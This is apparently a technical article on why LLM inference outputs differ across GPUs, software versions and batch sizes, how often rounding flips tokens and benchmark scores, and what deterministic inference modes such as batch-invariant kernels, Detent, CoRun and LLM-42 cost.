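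Different choices do not always produce different bits. The outputs still matched on 7 of the 9 shapes, because most of the tuned settings affect only where and when the GPU does the work. The 72 candidates for generating tokens produced only four distinct outputs. The split factor, which is the number of parts into which split-K divides each sum, mattered most. For one shape where the outputs disagreed, the A100 and H100 both chose eight parts and the L40S chose four.

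In this experiment, the kernels always combined the parts in a fixed order and used ordinary FP32 arithmetic. A tuner that can also choose between kinds of arithmetic could produce more varied outputs. To test whether autotuning causes the difference, an operator can save the tuner's choices from one machine, load them on the other, and see whether the difference remains.

### Compilers and updates

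The same source code can give differently rounded results depending on how a compiler translates it. A GPU can multiply and then add as two operations, rounding after each, or fuse them into one operation that rounds once. Let x be 1 + 2⁻¹², and compute x × x − (1 + 2⁻¹¹) in FP32. The exact square is 1 + 2⁻¹¹ + 2⁻²⁴. With separate operations, the multiplication rounds away the 2⁻²⁴ and the answer is 0. The fused operation keeps it until the end and returns 2⁻²⁴. Both results follow the IEEE standard because they come from different sequences of operations.

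In FlashAttention-2, a popular set of attention kernels, Cankaya found that NVIDIA's compiler had fused a multiplication in one function with an addition in another. The result was rounded only once, where a reader of the source code would expect two roundings. Yang and colleagues warn that a driver update can also change the output bits of an unchanged program. Some programs ship without finished machine code for the user's GPU, so the driver translates them when they load, and a new driver may translate them differently.

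A library update may change nothing or affect the whole model. Cankaya compared versions of CUDA, NVIDIA's software platform, on A100s. Results were bit-identical between versions 12.8 and 12.9 in all 29 layers sampled. Between versions 11.8 and 12.1, the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B, the vectors that pass from layer to layer, differed by 1% to 5% of their length. Rounding a number to BF16 changes it by at most 0.4%, but the errors build up through the layers. Cankaya attributes the difference to changes in the set of cuBLAS kernels, which are listed in the release notes for cuBLAS 12.0. The notes for the update from 12.8 to 12.9 list no kernel changes that target the A100. Release notes can help an operator decide which updates to test first, but only comparing outputs can show that an update is harmless.

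### The number of GPUs

Models too large for one GPU run on several, and whether the number of GPUs affects rounding depends on how the engine divides the work. With tensor parallelism, the GPUs share each layer. If a layer has to add 4,096 products for one output number, two GPUs can each add 2,048 and combine two partial sums, while four GPUs each add 1,024 and combine four. This changes how the additions are grouped, which can change the result. Each GPU also gets a smaller matrix, for which cuBLAS may choose a different kernel.

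With pipeline parallelism, each GPU holds a block of whole layers and passes its output to the next GPU. The transfer only copies numbers, so every sum keeps its original order. Cankaya ran Mistral Small 3 this way on one, two and four A100s, and the outputs were identical. When two deployments use different numbers of GPUs, the operator needs to know how each deployment divides the model. If both use only pipeline parallelism, the number of GPUs is unlikely to be why their outputs differ.

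### Which causes are largest

Cankaya roughly ranks the causes by how much they change a model's numbers. Quantization format and numerical precision have the largest effects, followed by the attention implementation and then the GPU model. Batch size, the degree of tensor parallelism and the difference between prefill and decode have smaller effects.

This is a sensible order for checking. Another reason to check number format first is that it can differ without anyone having chosen it. For example, a V100's tensor cores accept FP16 but not BF16, so an engine may have to run a BF16 model in FP16 on that GPU. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) found that 64% to 70% of coding prompts gave different outputs in FP16 and BF16. When both set-ups computed in FP32 instead, all outputs agreed.

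The ranking does not hold everywhere, and batch size can matter more than its low rank suggests. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) measured how much the internal values of Llama-3.1-8B shifted between setups as it processed a prompt. Changing the batch size in FP16 shifted them by a median of 0.17%, while going from FP32 to FP16 shifted them by 0.16%, even though the second comparison also changed the GPU. One likely explanation is that two FP16 runs that add numbers in different orders each have their own rounding errors, so they can differ from each other as much as either differs from an FP32 run.

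### Isolating one cause

The operator should first feed both systems the same tokens, including those of the answer, as Cankaya did in the batch tests. This is called teacher forcing.

The next step is to compare intermediate values to find the first operation whose outputs differ. This is easier in Hugging Face Transformers, a widely used library for running models, than in vLLM, whose public interface gives only log-probabilities. PyTorch can extract more from vLLM, but Cankaya warns that this method breaks easily between versions.

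Cooper and colleagues traced a single changed token to the attention kernel this way. They had already replaced the kernels for the model's linear layers, which multiply by weight matrices, with ones that add in the same order on every GPU. Qwen3-4B still chose a different token on the H100 at one point in a math problem, although its final answer was the same on all three GPUs. The first multiplication in the first layer matched on all three, but the attention result right after it differed on the H100 by about 0.00000006. The difference grew through later layers until the H100 had an exact tie between two tokens at a position where the other two GPUs had a margin of 0.0000038 nats.

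A kernel can also look faulty only because an earlier one passed it different inputs. Chen (2026), in *The Integer Alibi*, shows how to distinguish this from a real fault. Chen ran Qwen3-1.7B with 8-bit integer weights and activations in vLLM on a single RTX 4090, and changed only the kernel that multiplies the integers. Each kernel reproduced its own text after a restart, but none of 64 greedy answers matched between the two kernels.

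Chen then recorded the inputs to all 196 linear layers and gave identical inputs to both kernels. Integer addition has no rounding, so as long as the totals stayed within range, the order of addition could not cause a difference. Any difference therefore had to come from the steps after the sum, in which a kernel multiplies the total by two scale factors and rounds it to BF16. Multiplying in a different order, such as (total × a) × b instead of total × (a × b), can change the rounding. In this test, the outputs never differed by more than one BF16 step.

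To confirm the cause, Chen changed the weights' scale factors to powers of two. Multiplying by a power of two normally changes only the exponent, so it adds no rounding error. The two kernels then produced identical bits in every layer, and all 16 answers in the larger end-to-end test matched. This is stronger evidence than finding a suspicious kernel, because removing the suspected cause also removed the difference. But changing the scale factors also changes the model slightly, so this diagnostic test doesn't provide a ready-made fix.

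When two systems differ in several ways, the operator should change one thing at a time, for example by installing the same CUDA version on both before changing the attention kernels. If a change makes the difference smaller, that is a sign of progress even if the outputs still don't match. Cankaya found that the effects of separate causes roughly add up, and that correcting them one by one kept reducing the remaining error.

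A second card of the same model is a useful control. The cards that matched in Cankaya's tests included two A100s, one a plug-in card and the other a server module. But the same product name is not always enough. The server-module H100 has 132 active multiprocessors, while the plug-in version that Cooper and colleagues used has 114, so kernels that set the split factor by the number of multiprocessors could add in a different order on each.

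If two identical cards with identical software disagree, one of them may be defective. Running the same job on a third card, and swapping the first two between machines, can show whether the wrong result moves with the card. Hardware faults should be among the last explanations to consider, since an overlooked software setting can cause the same disagreement.

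## Estimating how often a rounding difference changes the text

An operator who has found the cause of a difference may still need to know how many answers it will change, and how badly. They can make a rough estimate by measuring how close the top two logits usually are and how much that gap changes from one set-up to the other.

### When a token flips

Under greedy decoding, rounding flips a token only if it shrinks the top token's lead over the runner-up by more than the lead itself, so a lead of 0.1 nats must shrink by more than 0.1 nats. Gond and colleagues found that almost none of the later tokens match after a flip, so the quantity to estimate is the chance that an answer contains at least one flip.

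Cooper and colleagues measured margins at 2.6 million positions in text written by three models. The median margin was between 4 and 19 nats, depending on the model, far too large for a rounding difference to close. But about 1% of positions had a margin below 0.1 nats, and about 1 in 10,000 had a margin below 0.001 nats. In this range, the share of positions with a margin below x is roughly ρx, where ρ is between 0.06 and 0.17 per nat.

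The shift is the difference between two GPUs' margins at the same position. Its measured median was 0.063 nats with BF16 arithmetic. Computing in FP32, a common remedy, cut the median to 0.000018 nats between an A100 and an L40S, and to 0.000036 nats when one of the GPUs was an H100.

The share of vulnerable positions is proportional to the shift, so a shift ten times smaller makes flips ten times rarer. Flips remain possible at any precision unless the two GPUs compute exactly the same values.

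### From one token to a whole answer

Cooper and colleagues estimate the chance that a given token flips as

p = ½ · E[P(g < |Δ|)]

where g is the margin, Δ is the shift and E is the average over shifts. The ½ is there because a shift can either widen or narrow the margin, and only narrowing can flip the token. An answer of L tokens avoids every flip with probability (1 − p)ᴸ, so it diverges with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴸ.

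This table works through the formula with ρ = 0.1 and the median shifts:

| | BF16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|
| Median shift (nats) | 0.063 | 0.000018 |
| Positions with a smaller margin | 0.63% | 0.00018% |
| Chance of a flip per token | 0.3% | 0.00009% |
| 300-token answers that diverge | 61% | 0.03% |
| 1,000-token answers that diverge | 96% | 0.09% |
| Length at which half have diverged | 220 tokens | 770,000 tokens |

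These figures are rough. They use the median shift, but the formula averages over all shifts, and occasional large shifts usually make that average larger than the median. The result also depends on the model. For 300-token answers in BF16, the estimate is 43% with ρ = 0.06 and 80% with ρ = 0.17.

Using the full distributions of margins and shifts, Cooper and colleagues compared the formula's predictions with 18 measured divergence rates, which ranged from 0.08% to 100%. The median ratio of predicted to measured rate was 1.5, so the formula gives the right order of magnitude but tends to predict too much divergence.

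The estimate may be too high partly because it treats margins and shifts as independent. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* found that shifts in one small model were about a quarter smaller where the model was least certain than where it was most certain. Near-ties may also cluster in some answers. An answer with five flips counts as diverged only once, so for the same number of flips, clustering would leave more answers unchanged.

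### Checking the assumptions

Khan and R (2026), in *Vega-Fafnir*, provide a separate test on a single RTX 4090. They ran Qwen3-0.6B in BF16 on 150 prompts, one token at a time, and limited each answer to 128 tokens. They then changed how the software grouped the same computation:

- Checking up to four guessed tokens in one pass, a technique called speculative decoding, changed 60% of answers.
- Padding the prompt changed 68%.
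- Processing four prompts together changed 69%.

Repeating the original method on 60 of the prompts changed none.

Across these three tests, 296 answers diverged. At the first different token, the original margin had a median of 0.125 nats and never exceeded 0.375. The median over all positions was 3.12. In 39% of cases, the top two logits were exactly tied. Cooper and colleagues also found a median margin of 0.125 nats where BF16 texts first differed between GPUs. In FP32, the corresponding medians were between 0.000011 and 0.000074 nats. Tokens therefore flip at smaller margins when the shifts are smaller, as the formula assumes.

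The value 0.125 recurs because BF16 represents logits between 16 and 32 in steps of 0.125. Margins between logits in that range can only be 0, 0.125, 0.25 and so on, so the straight line ρx approximates a step function.

The formula also assumes that a flip is equally likely anywhere in an answer. In Khan and R's speculative decoding test, 32% of answers had diverged by token 64. If the chance per token stayed constant, 54% would have diverged by token 128, which is reasonably close to the measured 60%. A token's position also didn't help predict flips, while its margin predicted them almost perfectly.

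*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* measured shifts with a different model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, by comparing sequences run alone with the same sequences in a batch of 32:

| Format | Typical shift (standard deviation, nats) | Flips in 32,640 positions |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 0.084 | 320 |
| FP16 | 0.011 | 45 |
| FP32 | 0.000012 | 0 |

The shifts are close to those between GPUs. FP16 has three more fraction bits than BF16, which should make its rounding steps 8 times finer, and the typical shift was about 8 times smaller. FP32 has another 13 bits, which should make the steps 8,192 times finer still, but the shift fell by a further factor of only about 870. With such fine steps, the errors that build up through the model matter more than the final rounding.

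The same paper shows why an operator shouldn't use a value of ρ measured on another workload. In an FP16 test on Wikipedia text, 4.3% of positions had a margin below 0.05 nats, and all 62 flips occurred at those positions. Cooper and colleagues' values of ρ would predict only 0.3% to 0.9% of positions in that range. A small model predicting someone else's text is much less certain than a larger one continuing its own greedy answer.

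An operator can measure margins by subtracting the log-probabilities of the top two tokens, which gives the same difference as subtracting their logits. The operator can then measure the shifts by running one set-up's answers through the other with teacher forcing. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Beyond Reproducibility* that a single run might be enough to estimate how sensitive a model is. They found similar variation in four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, in smaller versions of Google's Gemma 3, and on three NVIDIA GPUs and a Huawei chip. If the shifts are similar, models differ mainly in their margins and the length of their answers.

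The similarity is only approximate. Khan and R found somewhat larger shifts in Qwen3-1.7B than in Qwen3-0.6B. The evidence on batch size also conflicts. Fu and colleagues found more variation with larger batches, Yuan and colleagues found less, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* found almost no change from batch size 2 to 64. An operator should therefore measure shifts at the batch sizes the server uses.

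### Measured divergence

Cooper and colleagues ran three models in BF16 on an A100, an L40S and an H100 without any remedy. The table shows the percentage of problems for which at least two of the GPUs wrote different text, followed by the average position of the first different token:

| Test | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school math) | 89%, token 104 | 67%, token 65 | 71%, token 99 |
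| MATH500 (harder math) | 93%, token 189 | 80%, token 106 | 84%, token 204 |
| AIME'24 (competition math) | 100%, token 208 | 87%, token 153 | 100%, token 204 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 100%, token 145 | 31%, token 114 | 99%, token 131 |

A problem counts as diverged if any pair of GPUs disagrees in any of three repetitions, so two particular machines would disagree less often. Repetitions on the same GPU also differed in up to 25% of comparisons. Cooper and colleagues attribute this to changes in which requests shared a batch.

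*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al., NeurIPS) covers more set-ups, with 12 configurations that combine two GPU types (A100 and L40S), two GPU counts (2 and 4) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). On MATH500 in BF16, the output text differed between at least two configurations for 78% to 100% of problems, depending on the model. In FP16 the range was 36% to 88%, and in FP32 it was 2% to 9%.

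The study's best-known result is for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Its accuracy on AIME'24 varied across the 12 configurations with a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points. The length of its answer to a given question had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which doesn't reason at length, the figures were 1.71 points and 211 tokens. Part of the difference in length variation comes from the test's token limit, which was 32,768 per answer for reasoning models and 2,048 for the others.

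### Different words, different answers and different scores

Most changes in wording do not change the answer to a question. Khan and R compared 192 pairs of differing responses to multiple-choice questions, using only pairs where both responses named an option. The two responses named different options in only 2 pairs. The sample is small and the model is weak, but larger tests also find few changed outcomes.

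*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) ran four models twice with greedy decoding and identical settings on 6,596 versions of GSM8K questions. Between 1.2% and 2.3% of the results changed from correct to incorrect or the reverse. The changes went about equally in both directions, and average accuracy did not shift consistently. Verma's caching tests, described earlier, gave a similar result.

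Answers can change even when the model writes no explanation that could diverge. *Factorized Context Attention* (2026) scored the options of 225 multiple-choice questions with Qwen3-4B, first one question at a time and then in batches of eight. The batch size changed 6 answers in one version of the test and 5 in another. The total number of correct answers changed by at most three.

Net changes in the score are small because gains and losses mostly cancel. If c results change and each is equally likely to become correct or incorrect, the score typically moves by about √c questions. For example, if 30 of 1,000 results (3%) change, the score typically moves by about 5 or 6 questions, or 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points.

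An answer is more likely to change when the model is less consistent about it. If a model would answer a question correctly on a fraction q of the paths its text could take, the probability that one of two independent paths is correct and the other is wrong is 2q(1 − q). This is about 2% for q = 0.99 and 50% for q = 0.5. A hard benchmark can therefore have many more changed answers than GSM8K, even if the texts diverge equally often.

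A stable average doesn't protect someone who relies on one particular answer. It is even less relevant to an agent, because a change in wording can lead to a different action. In several of the set-ups described earlier, caching alone changed more than half of the agent episodes.

### How small benchmarks exaggerate changes in accuracy

AIME'24 has only 30 questions, each worth 3.3 points, so a standard deviation of 9.15 points may not mean that some configurations make the model much better than others. For comparison, if every run answered each of n questions independently, with the same chance of success a, the standard deviation of the score would be √(a(1 − a)/n). *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (2026) uses this binomial formula as a reference when testing quantized models.

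The table below applies it to Yuan and colleagues' BF16 results, with a set to each model's average accuracy over many sampled runs in FP32. All figures are in percentage points.

| Model | AIME'24, measured | AIME'24, reference | MATH500, measured | MATH500, reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 9.1 | 1.04 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 9.1 | 1.59 | 1.6 |
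| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 5.8 | 0.83 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 3.6 | 0.94 | 2.2 |

No measured value is clearly above its reference. The variation is what we would expect if changing the configuration only gave the model another try at each question, without affecting its ability. MATH500 has 500 questions, so chance differences in individual answers average out much better than they would on a smaller benchmark.

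Chance probably inflated the 9.15 figure as well. Benchmarks contain some questions that a model nearly always gets right and some it nearly always gets wrong, which makes the expected variation smaller than the reference. For the true standard deviation to be 9.1 points, this model would need about a 50% chance of answering nearly every AIME question correctly. The figure is also the largest of 20 that Yuan and colleagues report for BF16, and it comes from only 12 scores. Under the usual chi-square approximation, a standard deviation estimated from 12 values can easily be 0.59 to 1.41 times the true one.

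Yuan and colleagues' sampled runs allow a more direct test. If some configurations really made the model better, their advantage should remain after averaging many attempts. These are the lowest and highest AIME'24 scores of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B across the same six A100 configurations in BF16:

| Attempts per question | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, greedy | 36.7% | 53.3% |
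| 16, sampled | 53.1% | 56.9% |
| 64, sampled | 54.2% | 55.2% |

The gap shrinks from almost 17 points to 1. The gap was 2.2 points with 64 attempts in FP32, where rounding matters much less, so the remaining 1-point gap isn't evidence of a rounding effect. This test doesn't cover the L40S, whose greedy scores varied more than the A100's, so there could still be a real difference there.

Average answer length over a whole benchmark also varies much less than answer length on one question. If the lengths of different answers vary independently, a standard deviation of 9,200 tokens per question becomes about 1,700 tokens for the average over 30 questions. That is still enough to mislead someone comparing methods for shortening a model's reasoning.

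A large accuracy gap on a large benchmark needs a different explanation. Verma cites *The Silent Hyperparameter* by Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in which one distilled reasoning model's GSM8K accuracy varied by 16.6 points across five engines. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 questions, so the binomial standard deviation is at most 1.4 points. The causes included the engines' default settings as well as numerical differences. An operator who sees such a gap should compare settings before blaming rounding.

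### Sampling at nonzero temperature

When an engine samples its tokens, rounding has a less visible effect: it slightly changes the probabilities from which the engine draws.

Fu and colleagues measured these changes by running ten questions 50 times each alongside other questions, in batches of 2 to 16. About 90% of the probabilities they recorded varied by less than 0.01%, and about 1% varied by as much as 5%. The large changes were concentrated among tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9. The logits varied by similar amounts across all probabilities, but when one token is nearly certain, softmax converts that variation into much smaller changes in probability.

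With two candidate tokens and a temperature of 1, a small shift Δ in the margin changes a token's probability q by about q(1 − q)Δ. A shift of 0.063 nats moves a probability of 50% by 1.6 percentage points, but a probability of 99% by only 0.06 points.

Fu and colleagues conclude that this can substantially affect sampled text, which is true if someone wants to reproduce a sampled answer with the same seed. In the example above, two set-ups that draw the same random number choose different tokens with probability q(1 − q)|Δ|. With sampling, they can choose different tokens without a near-tie, but this is far from certain even at an exact tie.

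These two effects roughly cancel. If margins are spread evenly over the first few nats, with density ρ, averaging the flip probability over all margins gives ½ρ|Δ|, the same flip rate as greedy decoding. The result is the same at other temperatures. The calculation ignores any third candidate, and sampled text may contain more uncertain positions than greedy text. But it suggests that fixing the seed makes sampled answers about as reproducible as greedy ones.

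If the seeds differ, rounding hardly matters for a single answer. Redrawing a token with a probability of 50% changes it about half the time, so a shift of 1.6 points is small compared with the ordinary variation.

For benchmark scores, Yuan and colleagues recommend averaging several sampled runs and reporting error bars, with more runs for small benchmarks and 16-bit formats. As an alternative, they suggest a single greedy run in FP32, which is easier to reproduce but can misrepresent how the model performs when sampled. On AIME'24, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 43.3% with greedy decoding in all six FP32 configurations on A100s, but averaged about 54% over 64 sampled attempts, also in FP32.

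## Making one deployment repeat its outputs exactly

An operator may have to reproduce one particular answer, for example to debug it. Averaging several runs doesn't help with this, though it can give a reliable benchmark score. On fixed hardware and software, an exact repeat requires the sums behind the answer to use the same reduction order each time. The operator can process requests one at a time, use kernels whose reduction order doesn't depend on the batch, or let the order vary and correct the few tokens that change.

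### One request at a time

If a server handles each request alone, no other request can change the shape of the batch. The operator also has to turn off prefix caching. This approach needs no new software, but it is slow. With Llama-3.1-8B, Gond and colleagues measured 845 tokens per second for 10 simultaneous requests and 931 for 11. Each request got about 85 tokens per second in both cases, so the eleventh barely slowed the others. A server that ran the same requests one at a time would leave most of its capacity unused.

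PyTorch and NVIDIA's libraries also have flags that provide run-to-run determinism, mainly by avoiding atomic additions. Most forward passes already repeat from run to run, and the flags don't stop a library from choosing another kernel when the batch grows. They are more useful in training, where the backward pass, which computes how to adjust each weight, often uses atomic additions. In September 2025, LMSYS, the organization behind SGLang, published *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*. It describes a training system that needed the flags to make the training computation repeatable and new kernels to do the same for inference.

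### Batch-invariant kernels

Thinking Machines Lab made the 1,000 Feynman answers identical by writing batch-invariant kernels for normalization, matrix multiplication and attention, the three main operations that contain long sums. Operations that process each number separately need no change.

The four-number sum described earlier shows how a fixed order makes a result repeatable. Suppose that one user's row is 256, 1, 1, 1 and the GPU rounds every result to BF16. An ordinary kernel changes its method with the batch:

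- If the row is alone, the kernel splits it between two processing units and computes (256 + 1) + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258.
- If there are three other rows, one unit adds the whole row from left to right and gets ((256 + 1) + 1) + 1 = 256.

A kernel that always splits the row in the middle returns 258 in both cases, and one that never splits returns 256 in both. The exact sum is 259, so batch invariance makes the result repeatable but not exact. Either rule also slows the kernel somewhat, because always splitting adds an unnecessary step when there are many rows, and never splitting leaves a unit idle when there is only one.

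Normalization is the easiest operation to fix. The usual form, RMSNorm, divides a token's vector by its root mean square, which requires summing its squared entries. The batch-invariant version processes each vector on a single core. Gond and colleagues found that the lab's version was up to 50% slower than SGLang's default kernel, but normalization takes little of the total time. Zhao and colleagues found that in one decode step of Qwen3-235B-A22B, batch invariance added only 0.20 milliseconds across all the RMSNorm operations, compared with between 8.61 and 19.16 milliseconds for each of four groups of matrix multiplications.

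For matrix multiplication, the kernel uses the same tile size and tensor-core instruction at every batch size and doesn't use split-K. Large models usually have wide weight matrices, which provide enough tiles to keep the GPU busy without splitting the sums. Thinking Machines Lab reported a performance loss of about 20% compared with cuBLAS. Gond and colleagues found a much larger loss when they tested the lab's kernel on one of Llama-3.1-8B's multiplications. The kernel peaked at 194 trillion operations per second, against 527 trillion for cuBLAS. They attribute the gap to the lack of split-K and to features of newer GPUs that the kernel doesn't use.

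Some quantized models need another change, because an engine may scale all the activations in a batch by one common factor before it rounds them to 8 bits. A large value in one request then changes the rounding in all the others, even if the terms of every sum are added in the same order. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that the engine has to use a separate factor for each token or set the factors in advance.

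Attention needs two changes. First, the engine has to write the new tokens' keys and values into the cache before the attention kernel runs, so that the kernel reads cached and new tokens in the same layout. In the earlier example, where each block holds 32 tokens, 80 cached tokens and 48 new ones then take four blocks, the same as 128 new tokens.

The kernel also has to split the sum over earlier tokens into parts of a fixed size. Ordinary split-KV sets the number of parts according to the batch. With a fixed size of 256, a sum over 600 tokens always has the parts 1–256, 257–512 and 513–600, and a longer text only adds tokens at the end. Fixing the number of parts instead of their size is less reliable. Three equal parts would end at tokens 200, 400 and 600 in a 600-token text, but at 300, 600 and 900 in a 900-token text. The result for token 600 could then depend on whether the model generated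 it or processed it as part of a longer prompt.

Chunked prefill can still cut a part in two. LMSYS describes an example with two 6,000-token prompts on a server that processes at most 8,192 tokens per pass and uses parts of 2,048 tokens. The normal scheduler fills the first pass with the whole first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second, so the cut falls 144 tokens into the second prompt's second part. If the first prompt were shorter, the cut would fall elsewhere. SGLang's deterministic mode cuts only at multiples of 2,048, so it leaves those 144 tokens for the next pass.

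For sampling above temperature 0, SGLang adds random noise to each logit and picks the token with the highest total. The noise follows the Gumbel distribution, so this selects each token with exactly its softmax probability. A hash function generates the noise from the request's seed, so the same logits and seed give the same token in any batch.

### What the deterministic modes cost

SGLang has a deterministic mode and vLLM has a batch-invariant mode, each of which an operator can turn on with one setting. Estimates of the cost vary widely:

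| Date and source | Software and model | Cost compared with normal operation |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab | The lab's kernels in vLLM | 42 seconds instead of 26 for one job (62% longer) |
| September 2025, LMSYS | SGLang, Qwen3-8B | 24% to 46% longer with the two faster attention options, 34% on average |
| January 2026, Gond and colleagues | SGLang, Llama-3.1-8B | 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second in offline jobs |
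| August 2026, Zhao and colleagues | vLLM, three large models | Up to 74% fewer tokens per second |
| November 2026, Xin and colleagues | SGLang, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.6 to 6.3 times the latency per output token |
| November 2026, Xin and colleagues | vLLM, the same two models | 2.8 to 10.3 times the latency per output token |

The later tests used larger models and heavier loads, so these figures don't show that the modes have become slower. Xin and colleagues tested SGLang's mode on the small model that Gond and colleagues had used, and found that it ran 1.76 times as fast in a 2026 version of SGLang as in the older version. In the newer version, the mode raised the median response time by 39% to 49%.

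The deterministic mode can slow responses more under heavier load, because a slower server can fall behind on incoming requests. In Gond and colleagues' test, it raised the median response time from 2.15 to 4.64 seconds at 12 requests per second, and from 2.84 to 10.6 seconds at 18 requests per second. Some of the highest ratios that Xin and colleagues report also come from runs in which the queue kept growing. An operator should measure the slowdown at the expected load, because a test on a nearly idle server will underestimate it.

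Deterministic kernels slow every request on the server, including those that don't need exact repeats. When one of 11 simultaneous requests needed determinism, Gond and colleagues had to switch the whole batch to these slower kernels, and total speed fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second.

vLLM's mode is still in beta, according to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*. It runs on NVIDIA GPUs from the A100's generation onward, some AMD Instinct GPUs, and Intel GPUs. The developers have validated it for a list of models that includes several from the DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS families, and other models may or may not work. With tensor parallelism, the mode adds the GPUs' partial results in a fixed order and disables some faster routines. It does not yet support tensor parallelism for the few models whose vectors don't fill a multiple of 16 bytes, because the engine may switch between two ways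 of adding them as the batch grows.

### Faster ways to fix the order

DeepSeek designed its own kernels to be batch-invariant from the start. According to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company replaced cuBLAS throughout with its own library, DeepGEMM, and gave up split-K in most cases. For attention, it wrote two kernels. One processes each text on a single multiprocessor, which is efficient when there are enough texts to fill the GPU. The other spreads each text over several multiprocessors and handles the leftover texts when there are too few to fill the GPU. Both add numbers in the same order, so switching between them doesn't change any bits.

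The company describes the overhead of its batch-invariant attention as negligible and its matrix multiplication as at least as fast as split-K in most major cases, but its account of these kernels includes no timings. Xin and colleagues provide some independent support. When they put DeepGEMM and their own kernels for combining results across GPUs into otherwise standard engines, GPU time per output token rose by only 0.6% for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 2.8% for Llama-3.1-70B. Much of the overhead in the table therefore seems to come from the particular kernels and settings the engines use, and better ones could reduce it.

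Xin and colleagues built Detent, a system that keeps many of the engines' fast kernels. Many of these kernels are batch-invariant on their own, so a request's output bits change only when the engine selects a different kernel or setting for a different batch. Detent analyzes the selection code, finds the few values through which the batch affects the selection, and holds them constant. For the attention kernels in their main tests, holding three values constant was enough.

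The best fixed values depend on the traffic, so Detent tunes them in advance on a similar workload. Tuned this way, its median latency per output token was 8% to 11% higher than the standard engines', averaged over the workloads. On a workload of long documents, Detent took 4.17 times as long with values tuned for short chats as it did with values tuned for that workload. Changing the values can also change the output, so an operator who wants to reproduce an answer later has to record them.

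CoRun, from Zhao and colleagues, fixes the shape of the batch instead. It processes each prompt alone, then generates tokens in a batch that always has 256 slots, filling unused slots with dummy tokens. This is enough to make outputs repeat exactly when the kernels are position-invariant, and CoRun replaces or restricts the two exceptions described earlier.

CoRun, which uses a fixed batch size, raised throughput by 15% to 324% over vLLM's batch-invariant mode. In a test on three large models, 32 prompts produced the same tokens and log-probabilities whether each ran alone or in a batch of 32, though each answer had at most eight tokens. CoRun works best for large offline jobs that keep most of the batch's slots full. With only one active request, it was slower than the batch-invariant mode once the batch had more than 64 slots.

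### Correcting tokens afterward

LLM-42, which Gond and colleagues built on SGLang, generates tokens with ordinary fast kernels and checks them before showing them to the user. It relies on the fact that a different batch rarely changes the chosen token. For a request that needs determinism, it works as follows:

1. The engine processes the prompt without batching it arbitrarily with other prompts, which makes the first token repeatable.
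2. It generates several dozen more tokens in ordinary batches.
3. It runs the model over those tokens again in a single verification pass. This pass always has the same number of tokens, with padding if necessary, so its reduction order is fixed.
4. It keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, replaces the mismatched token with the one from the verification pass, and discards everything after it. Generation resumes from there.

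Suppose the fast kernels produce "the red car stopped", but the verification pass gives "bus" after "the red". The engine keeps "the red", adds "bus" and discards "car stopped". Even when every token matches, the cached keys and values may differ in their last bits from those of the verification pass, so the engine overwrites them with the verified ones. Each verification pass yields at least one new token, so generation always advances.

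Checking more tokens at once makes verification more efficient per token, but a mismatch then wastes more work. The engine recomputed 6.81% of tokens when it checked 32 at a time and 46.41% when it checked 256. Gond and colleagues therefore verify short stretches from several requests together, for example 32 tokens from each of eight requests.

The main advantage of LLM-42 is that requests skip the check if they don't need determinism. In a test with one deterministic request among 11, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, 2% fewer than standard SGLang. When 12 requests arrived per second and 2% of them were deterministic, the median response time rose by 3%. When every request was deterministic, LLM-42 was still faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of eight offline workloads and 6% slower on the other.

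Later tests are less favorable to LLM-42. Xin and colleagues moved it to a newer version of SGLang and compared it with their own system, Detent, on the same small model. Detent made every request deterministic. LLM-42's median response time was still 15% to 20% longer than Detent's when only 2% of LLM-42's requests were deterministic, and about four to five times as long when all of them were. The researchers also checked that their version of LLM-42 ran within 1.1% of the official one in online tests.

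The overhead also depends on the model. Zhao and colleagues found that LLM-42 discarded 18% of the tokens it generated with Qwen3-8B, 24% with Qwen3-32B and 45% with Qwen3-30B-A3B. They suggest the last figure is high because rounding can change which experts that model uses. Chu and colleagues' MarginGate reduces the overhead by checking only tokens whose decision margin is small enough that rounding could change the choice.

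LLM-42 is most useful when only a few requests need exact repeats and the load varies. It is less suitable for agents because the prototype can't reuse cached text from earlier turns.

### Why reinforcement learning drove adoption

Much of the demand for deterministic inference came from reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model writes many answers, a scoring system rewards the good ones, and a trainer adjusts the weights to make those answers more likely. Most teams use a fast inference engine to write the answers and a separate training engine to update the weights.

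In the simplest methods, the update is correct only if both engines assign the same probability to each token, a condition called on-policy training. Suppose the inference engine samples a token with probability 0.5, but the trainer calculates 0.4 from the same weights. The trainer is then using answers from what is in effect a slightly different model. Importance weighting can compensate by multiplying the token's contribution to the update by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, but it works less well when the two probabilities are far apart.

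Yao, Liu and colleagues found tokens to which vLLM gave a probability of 1 and the trainer gave 0, even though both used the same weights. The rounding shifts described earlier are much too small to explain such a gap directly, so probably either the two engines also differ in some other way or something in the model amplified a small difference.

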